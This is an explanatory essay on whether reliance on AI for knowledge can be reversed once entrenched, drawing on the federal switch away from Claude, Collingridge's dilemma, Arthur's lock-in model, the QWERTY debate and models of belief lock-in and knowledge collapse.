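# Can societies reverse AI's influence over knowledge once it is entrenched?

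## What entrenchment and reversal mean

AI systems write, select and deliver a growing share of what people and institutions take as knowledge. Whether a society that depends on these systems could still change course is a question for economics and law as much as for computer science. Research on it builds on an older literature about technologies that become hard to give up. The word "reverse" can be confusing because it can mean either fixing a wrong answer or doing without AI altogether. A recent case from the United States government shows how different these are.

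Thousands of State Department staff use an internal chatbot, StateChat, to summarise, draft and translate, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. In early 2026 it ran on Anthropic's model Claude. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. By 2 March the department was switching to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to The Straits Times' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic*. Staff kept their chatbot, but the new model's data ended in May 2024, about a year before Claude's, which ran to June 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports both dates and attributes Claude's to an unnamed source. An officer who asked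 about a government that fell between those dates would get a poor answer, or none, unless the tool looked up newer documents.

"Going back" could have meant three things here. Suppose StateChat had been mistranslating a foreign minister. The department could keep the model but get the error fixed or change the rules under which the model runs, which is correction. It could replace the model with another, as it did in March, which is a change of supplier. Or it could give the work back to officers and human translators. This is restoration, the return of a task to people or to methods that do not need AI. An institution that can do one of these may not be able to do the others.

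From the Pentagon's side, the quarrel with Anthropic began as a failed attempt at correction. Officials wanted to keep the same model under different rules, and when the company would not agree, their remaining option was to change supplier. The State Department made that change in StateChat within days, and a source told FedScoop that the episode vindicated its decision to build the tool on several models. The Pentagon gave itself six months and overran. Claude was built into Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, and people there were still using it a week before the Pentagon announced that it had stopped, according to the BBC report in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such tools are "not just plug and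 play". The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, stopped easily because it was only testing Claude in a sandbox.

The Pentagon's difficulty is an example of entrenchment, in which a system has become much harder to change or abandon than it was when adopted. The switching cost is what a user or institution must spend or lose to move to an alternative, and it may have little to do with the price of the software. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, exchanging one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes far longer. Users inside the department expected the whole job to take up to 18 months, most of it spent on retraining tools, rebuilding integrations and revalidating surrounding systems, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months*.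 The Pentagon announced the end after about eight months, so either the estimate was too high or some of the rebuilding is still going on.

Lock-in is entrenchment so strong that a system stays in place even when most of those concerned would prefer another. The Pentagon's reliance on Claude did not clearly meet this definition. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Air Force Times, 2026) reported that many users there thought Claude better than the alternatives, and that some were preparing to return to it once the dispute ended. The leadership, however, wanted to stop using it. In Fortune (2026), a Pentagon official recalled the alarm at finding the department "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". Whether a system counts as locked in therefore depends on whose preferences are counted, a problem that is hard to avoid in defining the term.

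Restoration was rare. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, directed its employees to ChatGPT and Gemini. Brandsit's *How much does AI replacement cost?*, a weak source, reports one exception, in which some military units searched large data sets by hand in Excel, work that Claude had done in seconds. If the report is right, nobody had asked for this restoration, and it depended on someone still knowing how to do the work. Fallback capacity means the people, skills, records and procedures that let an institution do a task without AI.

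An institution can also have the authority to order a correction but no workable alternative left to switch to, a distinction Tran (2026) draws in *Who Can Change Course?* Tran argues that a state may keep full legal jurisdiction over a public service and still be unable to change its cloud provider without disrupting the service. Engineers would have to rewrite applications for a different interface, move large data sets, replace the identity and monitoring services, and rebuild any models they had fine-tuned, and staff would have to learn the new system.

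StateChat is a favorable case for reversal because one person could give the order, rival models were on sale, and the order left open whether the department should use AI at all. No one can give such an order to a whole society. Even this order met legal challenges. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic in August on the wider government restrictions, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's ban by two votes to one in September.

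### Producing knowledge and distributing it

AI can influence the production of knowledge, through research, reporting and records, or its distribution, through search, summaries and teaching, which affect what existing knowledge reaches people. StateChat distributes existing knowledge when it summarises or translates a cable, and adds to it when it drafts a report. An AI answer service, a chatbot or search feature that answers a question directly instead of only listing sources, mainly influences distribution. The International Trade Administration's plan to have Claude automate its analytical reports, which FedScoop found in the agency's published inventory, concerns production.

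Reversal depends on whether AI dominates only the distribution of knowledge or its production as well. If AI dominates only distribution, the original articles, archives and measurements still exist, and a reader who doubts a summary can check them. That reader needs an independent source, meaning a publisher, archive, researcher or community that produces knowledge without relying on the AI system in question. Once production also runs through AI, the record itself can contain errors, and a replacement model may learn them from it, so switching suppliers would do little good. Distribution can also affect production, because a summary that someone files becomes part of the record, and a researcher may cite it the following year.

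Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, worries about both at once, using journalism, content moderation and polling as examples. Wihbey argues that models learn from the human past, whereas democratic life often depends on knowledge people have not written down and preferences they have not yet revealed. If AI structures how these emerge, public knowledge may become a by-product of earlier AI output. Wihbey calls this danger "epistemic capture or lock-in". The argument concerns what could happen and does not establish how far it has already happened in any of the three fields.

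### The Collingridge dilemma

The easiest time to settle the terms of Claude's military use was before Maven depended on it, but few people could have said then which terms would matter. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in general terms in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid the harm a technology does, people must know about the harm and be able to change the technology. Early on they can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the motor car, whose design and use would have been easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the smog, the lead in petrol or what cars would do to social life. By the time everyone could see these effects decades later, hardly anyone could do much about them. *Collingridge and the Control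 of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) presents the argument as a formal dilemma, in which early control fails because people cannot predict the effects and late control fails because the technology has become rigid.

The rigidity comes mostly from interdependence. Other technologies adjust to the successful one until changing it means changing them too. Collingridge also saw other obstacles, which Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, think the many people who cite him neglect. Competition can narrow the options when every firm or country pursues the same approach and none looks for alternatives. Experts with a stake in a technology can shield it from criticism. The "Kehoe problem" concerns knowledge directly. When a few people dominate a research field, those who made a mistake also judge the evidence of it. The problem is named after the leading scientific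 authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings established a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to help, because he thought people choosing a young technology cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He advised favouring decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly, do little damage in the meantime and cost little to fix. He regarded this as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control, and to keeping options open. In practice, this means preferring several technical options to one, many small units to a few large ones and, where nobody can tell what a remedy would cost, whatever has low fixed costs. StateChat, which has several models, fits this advice, but the Pentagon's classified networks, where Claude was until recently the only model with clearance, do not. Collingridge admitted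 that flexibility is expensive, since it often means giving up economies of scale, and economists have ways of calculating what an open option is worth.

Croy argues that Collingridge's premise, that a technology's effects cannot be foreseen early on, undermines his remedy of keeping technologies correctable. If nobody in 1908 could foresee that cars would cause smog, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it, so a developer could not have known how much correctability to build in. Counting open options does not help, because the good ones must stay open, and identifying those takes prediction. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial. Croy answers that prediction comes in degrees (the electric car was new in 1990, but far more predictable than the car was in 1908), and he would settle for having some easily corrected options among those under development.

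The objection is strong when applied to how much to spend, but weaker when applied to which kind of tool to buy. A buyer could see that a tool that can use several models is safer than a tool that can use only one, even without foreseeing a quarrel over autonomous weapons.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, tests the dilemma against some forty years of managing environmental and safety risks and concludes that the tension is real but that its absolute form is wrong. Regulators often did catch up. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and later cleaned them up, partly because new machines tend to do harm through physical processes that scientists already understand. The risks of civil aviation and nuclear power were less well understood, but operators built in layers of precaution. Control was harder when the mechanism of harm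 was newly discovered, when the harm depended on people's own reactions, or when the technology was too loosely defined to regulate with a specific rule. The article puts AI in the last group. AI's influence over knowledge seems to have at least two of these features, since the damage would depend on what readers stop checking and what institutions stop doing for themselves. The article's optimism about late control also holds only if whatever is under strain does not suddenly collapse or pass a point of no return in the meantime.

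Some other critics whom Genus and Stirling discuss object that the dilemma separates technology from society, and early stages from late ones, too neatly, because design and use shape each other throughout. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge never said how to decide who counts as affected, or how those people would gain real influence over the decision. This is a large gap for systems that deliver knowledge, because they affect nearly everybody. Adam Thierer, in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), considers the dilemma mostly a restatement of the "pacing problem", the tendency of law to fall behind innovation, combined with an implicit argument for early restriction. That may be fair to some who invoke Collingridge, but his own remedy was trial and error in small steps.

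The historian Thomas Hughes called a similar hardening "technological momentum". He sought a middle position between the older views that technology drives society and that society shapes technology, and argued that each holds at a different stage of a system's life. People shape a young system by deliberate choice, but as it grows, and organisations, skills and habits form around it, the system increasingly shapes society. Hughes thought this especially true of large systems that combine machines with institutions. Momentum makes a system hard to steer, but not necessarily impossible to stop. Collingridge's account centres on what a decision-maker knows and what a remedy costs, whereas Hughes's emphasises people who have built their working lives around a technology, like the military users who preferred to wait for Claude's return.

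### When entrenchment is harmless

None of this makes entrenchment bad in itself. Literacy and printing are entrenched. A country that wanted to give up writing would have to rebuild its schools, courts and sciences from nothing, but hardly anyone regards that difficulty as a defect of writing. Persistence alone also doesn't show whether a technology is worth keeping. The historian David Edgerton (2008) points out that book production continues to increase, and that the world consumed more coal in 2000 than in 1950 or 1900, yet far more people would welcome the end of coal than the end of books.

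Printing also shows that a medium can be permanent while its contents stay open to challenge. A publisher can issue a corrected edition, a rival press can print a rebuttal, and a reader can compare the two. An AI answer service could become as permanent as the printed book and do little harm if its users could still discover its mistakes and take their questions elsewhere. These conditions may not last, because adoption can reinforce itself and the alternatives may shrink as more people rely on the service.

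## How reliance on AI for knowledge becomes hard to undo

Reliance on AI could become hard to undo in four ways. A service may improve as more people use it, which attracts still more users. The forums and reference works that people used before may shrink. Institutions may rebuild their procedures and software around AI. Text written by AI may become part of what people and later models learn from. Some of these make users dependent on a particular supplier and others on AI in general, so a remedy for one kind of dependence may do nothing for the other.

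### Returns that grow with adoption

Some technologies become worse value as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive once engineers have used the best dam sites. Other technologies improve with use, because makers learn from experience or because each user benefits from having other users. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. The economic-history article *Path Dependence* points out that a railway benefits more from a track gauge when more of its connecting lines use the same one.

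The Stanford economist W. Brian Arthur worked out what happens when two technologies of the improving kind compete to replace an older one. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, supposed that people arrive one at a time, in random order, as their old equipment wears out. Each must then choose system A or system B and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also values a system more if others have already adopted it. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that people value their preferred system at 10 and the other at 8, and that each earlier adopter adds 0.1. If *a* people have already chosen A and *b* have chosen B, a newcomer compares these values:

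| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer who prefers A | 10 + 0.1*a* | 8 + 0.1*b* |
| Newcomer who prefers B | 8 + 0.1*a* | 10 + 0.1*b* |

At first people follow their own taste, so A's lead over B rises and falls at random. Someone who prefers B gives up 2 by choosing A. When A leads by 20 adopters, its larger following makes up exactly that difference. Beyond 20, everyone chooses A whatever their taste, and the lead can only grow. The same happens in B's favour if B gets 20 ahead. One system will eventually reach a lead of 20, which in this example takes about 400 newcomers on average. Neither system starts with an advantage, but one that happens to get 10 ahead has roughly a three-in-four chance of taking the whole market.

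Each person in the model chooses what is best for them at the time, but if people had arrived in a different order, a different option would have won. This is path dependence, in which an outcome depends on the order of earlier choices as well as on the options' current merits.

Changing the result afterwards is expensive. Suppose A leads by 100. A newcomer who prefers B would lose 2 on taste by choosing A but gain 10 from its larger following, so the government would have to pay her more than 8 to choose B. A newcomer who prefers A would want more than 12. Paying only the people who already like B would stop A's lead from growing but would not reliably close it, because the others would keep choosing A about as often. To give B a self-sustaining lead, the government would have to pay newcomers of both kinds until 121 in a row had chosen B, at a total cost of about 525. When neither system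 was ahead, it could have secured the same result by getting the first 21 newcomers to choose B, at a total cost of between 10 and 11.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) advises governments with a clear favourite to support it from the outset, because a small subsidy achieves nothing later. A large subsidy may drive out the leading system, so subsidies are a poor way to keep both in use. If people choose partly by guessing which system will win, their guesses help to bring about that result, and the paper notes that even rational expectations can strengthen lock-in.

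This result holds only if returns keep growing. If they level off, both systems can survive. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market into the 1920s because one was more efficient, the other could handle a wider range of cotton, and manufacturers had access to different grades. AI answer services plausibly have some increasing returns. Users' questions and complaints show a developer where its product fails, their subscriptions help pay for the next model, and other firms write software for whichever service is popular. But once a service has hundreds of millions of users, its developer may learn very little from another million.

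Arthur's model also assumes that adopters keep their choice for good and that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices strategically. Both assumptions fit AI badly, because a person can open two chatbots side by side and a company that has fallen behind can cut its prices. The model therefore describes an organisation that has rebuilt its work around one system better than it describes an individual reader.

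*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes an unprecedented surge in the use of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for tasks that involve knowledge, and says they now rival search engines for questions that call for synthesis. Its authors all work at Google, which sells such systems, though the paper is mostly about the risks. This heavy use does not establish that Arthur's process is under way. To judge that, we would need to know whether the leading service is better because it has more users, and whether people who would prefer another service stay with it anyway.

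### The QWERTY dispute

In Arthur's model, a market can settle on the worse of two technologies. Economists have argued about whether real markets do this, mostly using the typewriter keyboard as their example.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how the QWERTY keyboard became the standard. In the late 1860s and early 1870s, Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter by trial and error so that the metal arms carrying the letters would jam less often. The firearms maker Remington took over the machine in 1873 and finished the layout. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs soon avoided the jamming altogether, and some had a home row of ten letters that suffice for over 70% of English words. But by the mid-1890s the industry was moving rapidly towards QWERTY, just as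 the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

Paul David, an economic historian also at Stanford, attributed this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and had been adapted to Remington's keys. He named three causes. First, the layout a typist had memorized had to match the machine's, so the value of the training and the machine depended on each other. Second, every office that bought a QWERTY machine made QWERTY training more worthwhile, and every trained typist made the machine more attractive to the next office. Third, typists could not easily unlearn the layout, while manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.

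Lock-in to an inferior standard also requires a better alternative. David's candidate was the keyboard layout that August Dvorak, an education professor, patented in the 1930s. US Navy experiments in the 1940s apparently showed that the extra speed would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of their return to full-time work.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis searched for those experiments. Their paper *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) reported "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak, and *Typing Errors* (1996), their article in Reason, describes the search. They could not find the Navy report in libraries or archives, but a group of Dvorak enthusiasts had a copy. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak machines, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists took further training on QWERTY and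 gained 28%.

The comparison was badly flawed. For the Dvorak group, the experimenters compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY group, they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four was enough to cut the measured gain by almost half. Without that step, the QWERTY gain would be around 50%, still below the Dvorak group's 75%. It is also unclear from the report how the experimenters chose the QWERTY typists or whether those typists knew they were in an experiment. Dvorak himself, who owned the patent, was in charge of the Navy study, according to Earle Strong, a professor who later ran his own test.

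Strong's test, which the government's General Services Administration commissioned, was more careful. He retrained one group on Dvorak until they regained their old speed, which took 100 hours. Then he gave them and an equally able QWERTY group further training at the same time. According to *Dvorak keyboard layout*, he found no benefit from Dvorak in typing speed or training and recommended that the government keep QWERTY.

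Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about keyboards, but some teaching material does not reflect it. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix for simulation builders, presents QWERTY and the VHS video recorder as clear cases of an inferior technology winning. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David replied that his critics had misjudged what path dependence implies for policy. He had said in 1985 that one story could not establish how much of the world works this way, and Arthur had left the same question open in 1983.

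A second candidate is the nuclear reactor. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear power reactors* (2011) quotes the economist Robin Cowan, who argued that reactors cooled with ordinary water dominate the market although engineers consider other designs better. The US Navy had developed the water-cooled design for submarines, so it had a long head start by the time a civilian market appeared. But nobody spent comparable money on the alternatives, so their superiority remains partly a guess. Claims that the wrong technology won tend to have this problem. People argued for decades about which keyboard layout was better, even though they could measure words per minute. Comparing a world that relies on AI answers with one that kept its older sources would be far harder.

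Lock-in can do harm even when the winning technology was not inferior at the start, so the keyboard dispute matters less for AI than it may seem to. Arthur thought the most common real case was a technology that suited its time and stayed in use after conditions had changed, such as the narrow gauge of British railways. An AI service might likewise deserve its success in 2026 and become worse later, after its users had arranged their work around it.

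Liebowitz and Margolis also stress that leading products are often displaced. Microsoft's DOS displaced an earlier operating system, CP/M, and Windows then displaced DOS. They observe that DOS users could keep most of their hardware if they moved to Windows, but had to replace it if they moved to Apple's Macintosh. Newcomers can overturn an early lead, but this is much easier when people can keep what they have already paid for.

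### The shrinking of independent sources

In Arthur's basic model, one technology's success does not directly harm its rival, which merely fails to improve. Reliance on AI for knowledge may do more damage to the alternatives, because they often depend on their users to keep them going.

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public, shows how reliance on AI could become hard to undo. A programmer with a puzzling error message asks a chatbot instead of posting her question. She gets an answer, but it isn't public, so nobody else can find it, dispute it or add a better one. With fewer new questions, experts have less reason to visit, so the next programmer with an unusual problem waits longer for a reply and tries the chatbot sooner. Wikipedia is vulnerable in a similar way, because its editors start out as readers, and a reader who sees an article's contents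 only in an AI summary never sees the edit button. Commercial publishers also lose the visits that pay for their reporting.

Arthur briefly considered the case in which one technology's value depends on how many people have adopted the other, and he expected the same kind of threshold. Suppose that, in the earlier example, each new adopter adds 0.1 to the value of the system they join and takes 0.1 from the value of its rival. The lead at which everyone starts choosing the same system then falls from 20 adopters to 10. Lock-in comes sooner, and more of the work of undoing it is rebuilding the alternative.

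Counts of posts, edits and visits help measure how far this has gone, but a fall in any of them could mean several things. Some missing questions would have been duplicates that the site's volunteers would have closed. Programmers may have taken others to chat groups, company forums or a software project's discussion pages, where the knowledge still exists but is scattered and sometimes private. Other exchanges never take place between people at all, and only these are a clear loss to public knowledge. When an AI summary replaces a visit to Wikipedia, the encyclopedia loses no content immediately, but it may eventually lose an editor.

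A better test would compare forums on subjects that chatbots handle well with those on subjects they handle badly, or countries where people can easily use chatbots with countries where they can't. If activity fell only where chatbots were good and available, AI would be the likely cause. Researchers would also have to follow former contributors to find out whether the knowledge had moved because they were still answering questions elsewhere.

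Some of the knowledge missing from public sources may have moved into AI companies' own records. When a user tells a chatbot that its fix failed and explains what worked, the company may learn something that the user would once have posted on a public page. If the company uses such corrections to improve its model, the public source's loss adds to the company's increasing returns.

### AI inside procedures and software

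An institution usually starts by letting staff use an AI tool for a task they could do themselves. If the tool works, managers shorten deadlines and assign fewer people. Other departments send their material in the form the tool handles best. Programmers connect the tool to the databases, and auditors write their checks around its logs. Each step is sensible and most are small, but to remove the tool, the institution would have to undo them all at once. Staff may also have lost practice at the original task.

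David's three causes are all present here: the parts have to match, each added connection makes the next more worthwhile, and much of the investment is in habits that people cannot transfer. The costs are also divided as David found they were in the 1890s, when makers could change a keyboard cheaply but typists could not retrain. The Pentagon faced the same imbalance when it replaced Claude.

Reliance on AI has gone further in software development than in most fields. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes AI agents that plan a programming task, write the code, run the tests and use the results to decide on the next step. People used to write specifications mainly to explain a system's purpose to other people and provide input for their tools. In the newer methods, agents also derive plans, code and tests from the specification and check their results against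 it. They can use logs that once helped engineers find faults to make later decisions, and they follow written guidelines as commands.

Schieferdecker, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Berlin, expects new path dependencies as a result, and thinks control over the means of producing software will become a strategic question for states. This is a reasoned forecast, without measurements of how many organisations work this way. Traditional engineering documents are mostly permanent, and a person has approved each version. AI agents also produce plans, notes and discarded drafts that may last only as long as the task. An organisation that wanted its engineers to take over again might therefore have the finished code but no record of why it was written that way.

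The same methods could make it easier to change supplier. If an organisation keeps a clear specification and a full set of tests in formats that any agent can read, another supplier's agents could use them to rebuild or maintain the software. This would help little if the organisation wanted to stop using agents, because it would still need people who could read the code and had time to work through it.

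### AI text in the record

AI text enters the record through ordinary publication, as when a newspaper archives an article that a model drafted, and later models may learn its mistakes. Another section below covers how users and models can reinforce each other's beliefs in this way, but even without such a loop, one error in a trusted archive can mislead anyone who consults it.

Marchal and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Russell and colleagues that AI partly or fully generated about 9% of US news articles. They add that people now use models to make entire encyclopedias and knowledge bases. The 9% includes articles in which a model wrote only some passages. It does not measure how many contain errors, and an editor may have checked every line. Such estimates also depend on telling AI prose from human prose. If a method wrongly flagged one in every hundred human articles, those mistakes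 would account for nearly one of the nine percentage points. The same error rate would matter much more in a field where the true share was 2%.

The AI-written share of American news also does not show how much of the scientific literature or the wider web AI had written by late 2026. A scientist who uses a model to polish a paper's English still produced the measurements in it, whereas a website that publishes thousands of unchecked AI articles to attract advertising may have contributed nothing beyond the text. A single percentage for "AI text" would treat the two alike, although only the website clearly weakens the record as an independent source.

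The existing stock of writing slows this process. If a newspaper with 50 years of pre-AI archives publishes at the same rate for ten more years, with AI involved in 9% of its new articles, those articles will make up only 1.5% of the whole archive. But anything that began during those ten years is covered only in the newer part, where the share is 9%, and readers looking for current information will mostly consult that part too.

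Ending the use of AI would not remove the text it had already produced. If a newspaper stopped publishing AI-written articles tomorrow, the old ones would stay in its archive and in every work that had cited them, and the newspaper could not recall what people had already read and copied. Unless the articles were labeled when published, a librarian might be unable to tell later which ones AI had written.

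### Dependence on one supplier and dependence on AI

Imagining a month-long outage helps separate these two kinds of dependence. Users who could easily switch to a competitor if one company's service failed do not depend much on that company. They still depend on AI if their work would stop when every AI service failed. Most of the American agencies that dropped Claude for another model probably depend on AI in this way, without depending much on any one company.

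Growing returns can make people dependent on one supplier or on AI in general. People become tied to a supplier when it alone benefits from its users' corrections, or when other firms write software that works only with its product. When the benefit spreads, for example because staff learn to write instructions that any chatbot can follow, the dependence is on AI in general. The connections that an institution builds into its software can have either effect, depending on whether they use common formats. The loss of independent sources and the presence of AI text in the record, however, are much the same whichever company is ahead.

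Arthur's model can represent competition between AI companies or competition between AI and human-written sources, depending on what A and B stand for. If they are two AI companies, people cannot go back to the older technology, because the model assumes they choose only after their old equipment has worn out. If A instead stands for all AI answer services and B for sources that people write and maintain, a customer who switches from one AI company to another still counts as an adopter of A. Fierce competition among the companies makes their products cheaper and better, which makes changing supplier easier and may increase A's lead over B.

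Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009) extended Arthur's work to explain how a market might leave a path once it is locked in. They argued that the market and the technology together cannot break the lock-in, and that a third force has to disrupt it from outside. For dependence on a single supplier, that force might be a rule requiring companies to let customers take their data and settings elsewhere. Dependence on AI itself would need a different remedy, because such a rule would not bring back a forum's volunteers or the people who used to do the work.

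## What formal models say about recovery

Some systems return to their old state once the disturbance ends. Others pass a tipping point, a level of some quantity beyond which the system moves by itself towards a different resting state. A village shop that needs 200 customers may close when a new supermarket leaves it with 150, and it will not reopen merely because the supermarket fails. When a system does not return to its old state after the cause of the change is removed, this is called hysteresis.

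Mathematical models of AI and shared knowledge differ on whether societies can recover by relying on AI less. Beliefs can recover once people trust AI less if the problem is that it repeats their own mistaken views back to them, but withdrawing AI may come too late if the problem is that people stop learning.

### Beliefs that users and AI repeat to each other

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of users who consult one AI system about an unknown quantity, such as the average effect of a drug. At each step, every user makes a new, imperfect measurement and reports her belief to the AI, which combines all the reports and sends the result back. Each user treats this result as independent evidence, although it contains her own earlier report. She therefore counts her evidence twice and becomes too confident. She then passes that confidence to the AI, which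 spreads it to everyone else.

A trust matrix records how much weight each party gives to another's stated confidence. A weight of 1 means taking it at face value, and a weight of 0.1 means counting it at a tenth. The full matrix has a row and a column for each of the *N* parties, meaning the AI and its *N* − 1 users, but the users are all alike, so a shorter version holds the same information:

| | Weight on the AI | Weight on each user |
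|---|---|---|
| The AI | 0 | λ₁ |
| Each user | λ₂ | 0 |

The zero at the bottom right means that users do not talk to each other. Each time confidence passes from the users to the AI and back, it is multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is at most 1, fresh measurements eventually outweigh the repeated ones and beliefs converge on the truth. Above 1, repeated measurements accumulate faster than fresh ones, and the group settles with growing confidence on a value that is almost certainly wrong.

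With 100 users, the group crosses the threshold if λ₁ and λ₂ are both above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues caution that very large groups may not meet this seemingly weak condition, because people give each member of a large group less weight. The outcome also depends on how the AI combines reports. If it averaged them, giving each user a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), the product would equal λ₂, and false beliefs would take hold only if users trusted the AI more than themselves.

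The paper defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, but its equations imply that beliefs recover if trust later falls below the threshold. The paper does not prove this inference. Its theorem on changing trust covers only trust that always stays above the threshold, so it neither supports nor contradicts the inference.

Suppose an AI and each of its 100 users trust each other with a weight of 0.11. The number of users times the two weights is 1.21. A round trip between a user and the AI takes two steps, so repeated confidence grows by a factor of 1.1, the square root of 1.21, at each step. If both weights then drop to 0.09, the product falls to 0.81, and the repeated confidence is multiplied by 0.9 at each step while new measurements keep arriving. Fifty steps of growth multiply the repeated confidence by about 117, and reversing that takes about 45 steps of decline, or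 roughly 0.9 steps for each step of lock-in. Recovery would take much longer if trust fell only slightly below the threshold of 0.1, where the product is 1.

This model has a tipping point for trust but no hysteresis, because the same level of trust separates error from recovery whether trust is rising or falling. The hard part would be getting trust to fall, since users who already agree with the AI have no obvious reason to doubt it. The developer could break the loop without persuading them by stopping the AI from learning from users' reports, which would set λ₁ to zero. A real AI system might still repeat what it had already learned until the developer retrained it.

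Recovery also depends on users continuing to gather their own evidence. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each receive one piece of evidence at the start and none afterwards. They repeatedly average the opinions of those they listen to with the output of an AI system trained on the population's opinions. Eventually everyone agrees, but the AI may have given some people's evidence too much weight. These assumptions imply that removing the AI at that point would change nothing, because people would be averaging identical opinions. Only new evidence could correct the shared opinion.

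The paper's own results are about avoiding such errors. An AI system that updates quickly tracks current opinion, which already overrepresents a majority whose members mostly listen to each other. Its answers reinforce that bias. When the designer is unsure how divided the society is or who uses AI, there is a range of training weights that reliably improves learning if the system updates slowly enough, but not if it updates too quickly.

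Local services, such as a newspaper or website for one community or subject, improve learning in all the environments the paper considers. Replacing them with a single global system worsens learning on at least one subject. But in the model, each local service draws on people who know its subject, so the results may not apply to a local newspaper that copies its articles from elsewhere.

### Testing the belief loop

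Qiu and colleagues simulated the loop with 100 agents, each played by the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents began with opinions on one of four contested questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline will benefit young people. They consulted an "authority", another copy of the model, which had learned its views from the agents. On all four questions, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale, and eight runs gave similar results.

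The experiment shows that language models can behave in this way, but its instructions encouraged them to. The instructions described the authority as having expertise and set how much the agents should trust it. They also required an "unambiguous stance" and forbade agents to call the issue complex, which may partly explain why opinions ended up at the extremes. The agents received no new evidence from outside, so the simulation could not show whether they would have recovered.

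For evidence about real people, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts users mentioned, arranged them in a tree of related topics, and measured how widely the concepts were spread across it. A low score meant users were writing about similar things. The main tests covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

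If the loop was reducing diversity, the score should have fallen over time. It fell for users of GPT-4 but rose for users of GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers included all concepts, it fell for both.

They also expected the trend in diversity to turn downwards whenever the site switched to a new version of a model, because developers train new versions on more recent human data. On the main measure, this happened at all three switches in their data. But the result for the last GPT-3.5-turbo update depended on the measure, and one alternative measure suggested that diversity increased. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, adjusting for who they were, when they wrote and other differences. In this analysis, the estimated effect of updates on diversity was negative on all six measures, but it was statistically significant on only two, and not on the main one.

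Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why diversity dropped. For example, a new version may be better at some tasks, so people use it more for those. Writing about fewer topics is also very different from holding a false belief. GPT-4 data were missing for four months, a gap that might have shown whether diversity recovered without the model. The researchers adjusted for the gap but did not test for recovery, and users could have kept using GPT-4 elsewhere.

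### Knowledge that people stop producing

AI can also lead people to produce less new evidence. The working paper *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis learns about both. She is rewarded for treating the patient, while what she adds to general knowledge mostly helps other doctors. If AI can diagnose the patient accurately, she has less reason to do the work, and medicine loses whatever she would have discovered. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead of posting on Stack Overflow is a similar case.

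The model measures the stock of general knowledge by its precision, *X*, which is higher when people's picture of the world is more accurate. Each period's stock determines the next period's, *X*′:

*X*′ = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(*X* + *kIe*))

Here *e* is the effort each person puts into learning, *I* is the size of the community that pools its findings, and *k* converts effort into shared knowledge. Σ² measures how much the world changes between periods. These changes make old knowledge less useful, so a community that stops learning gradually loses what it knew.

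People's effort to learn depends on *X*. The model assumes that knowledge of a case is useless without general knowledge, just as a list of symptoms is useless to someone who knows no medicine. People therefore have more reason to learn when *X* is high. More accurate AI reduces their effort at any given level of *X*.

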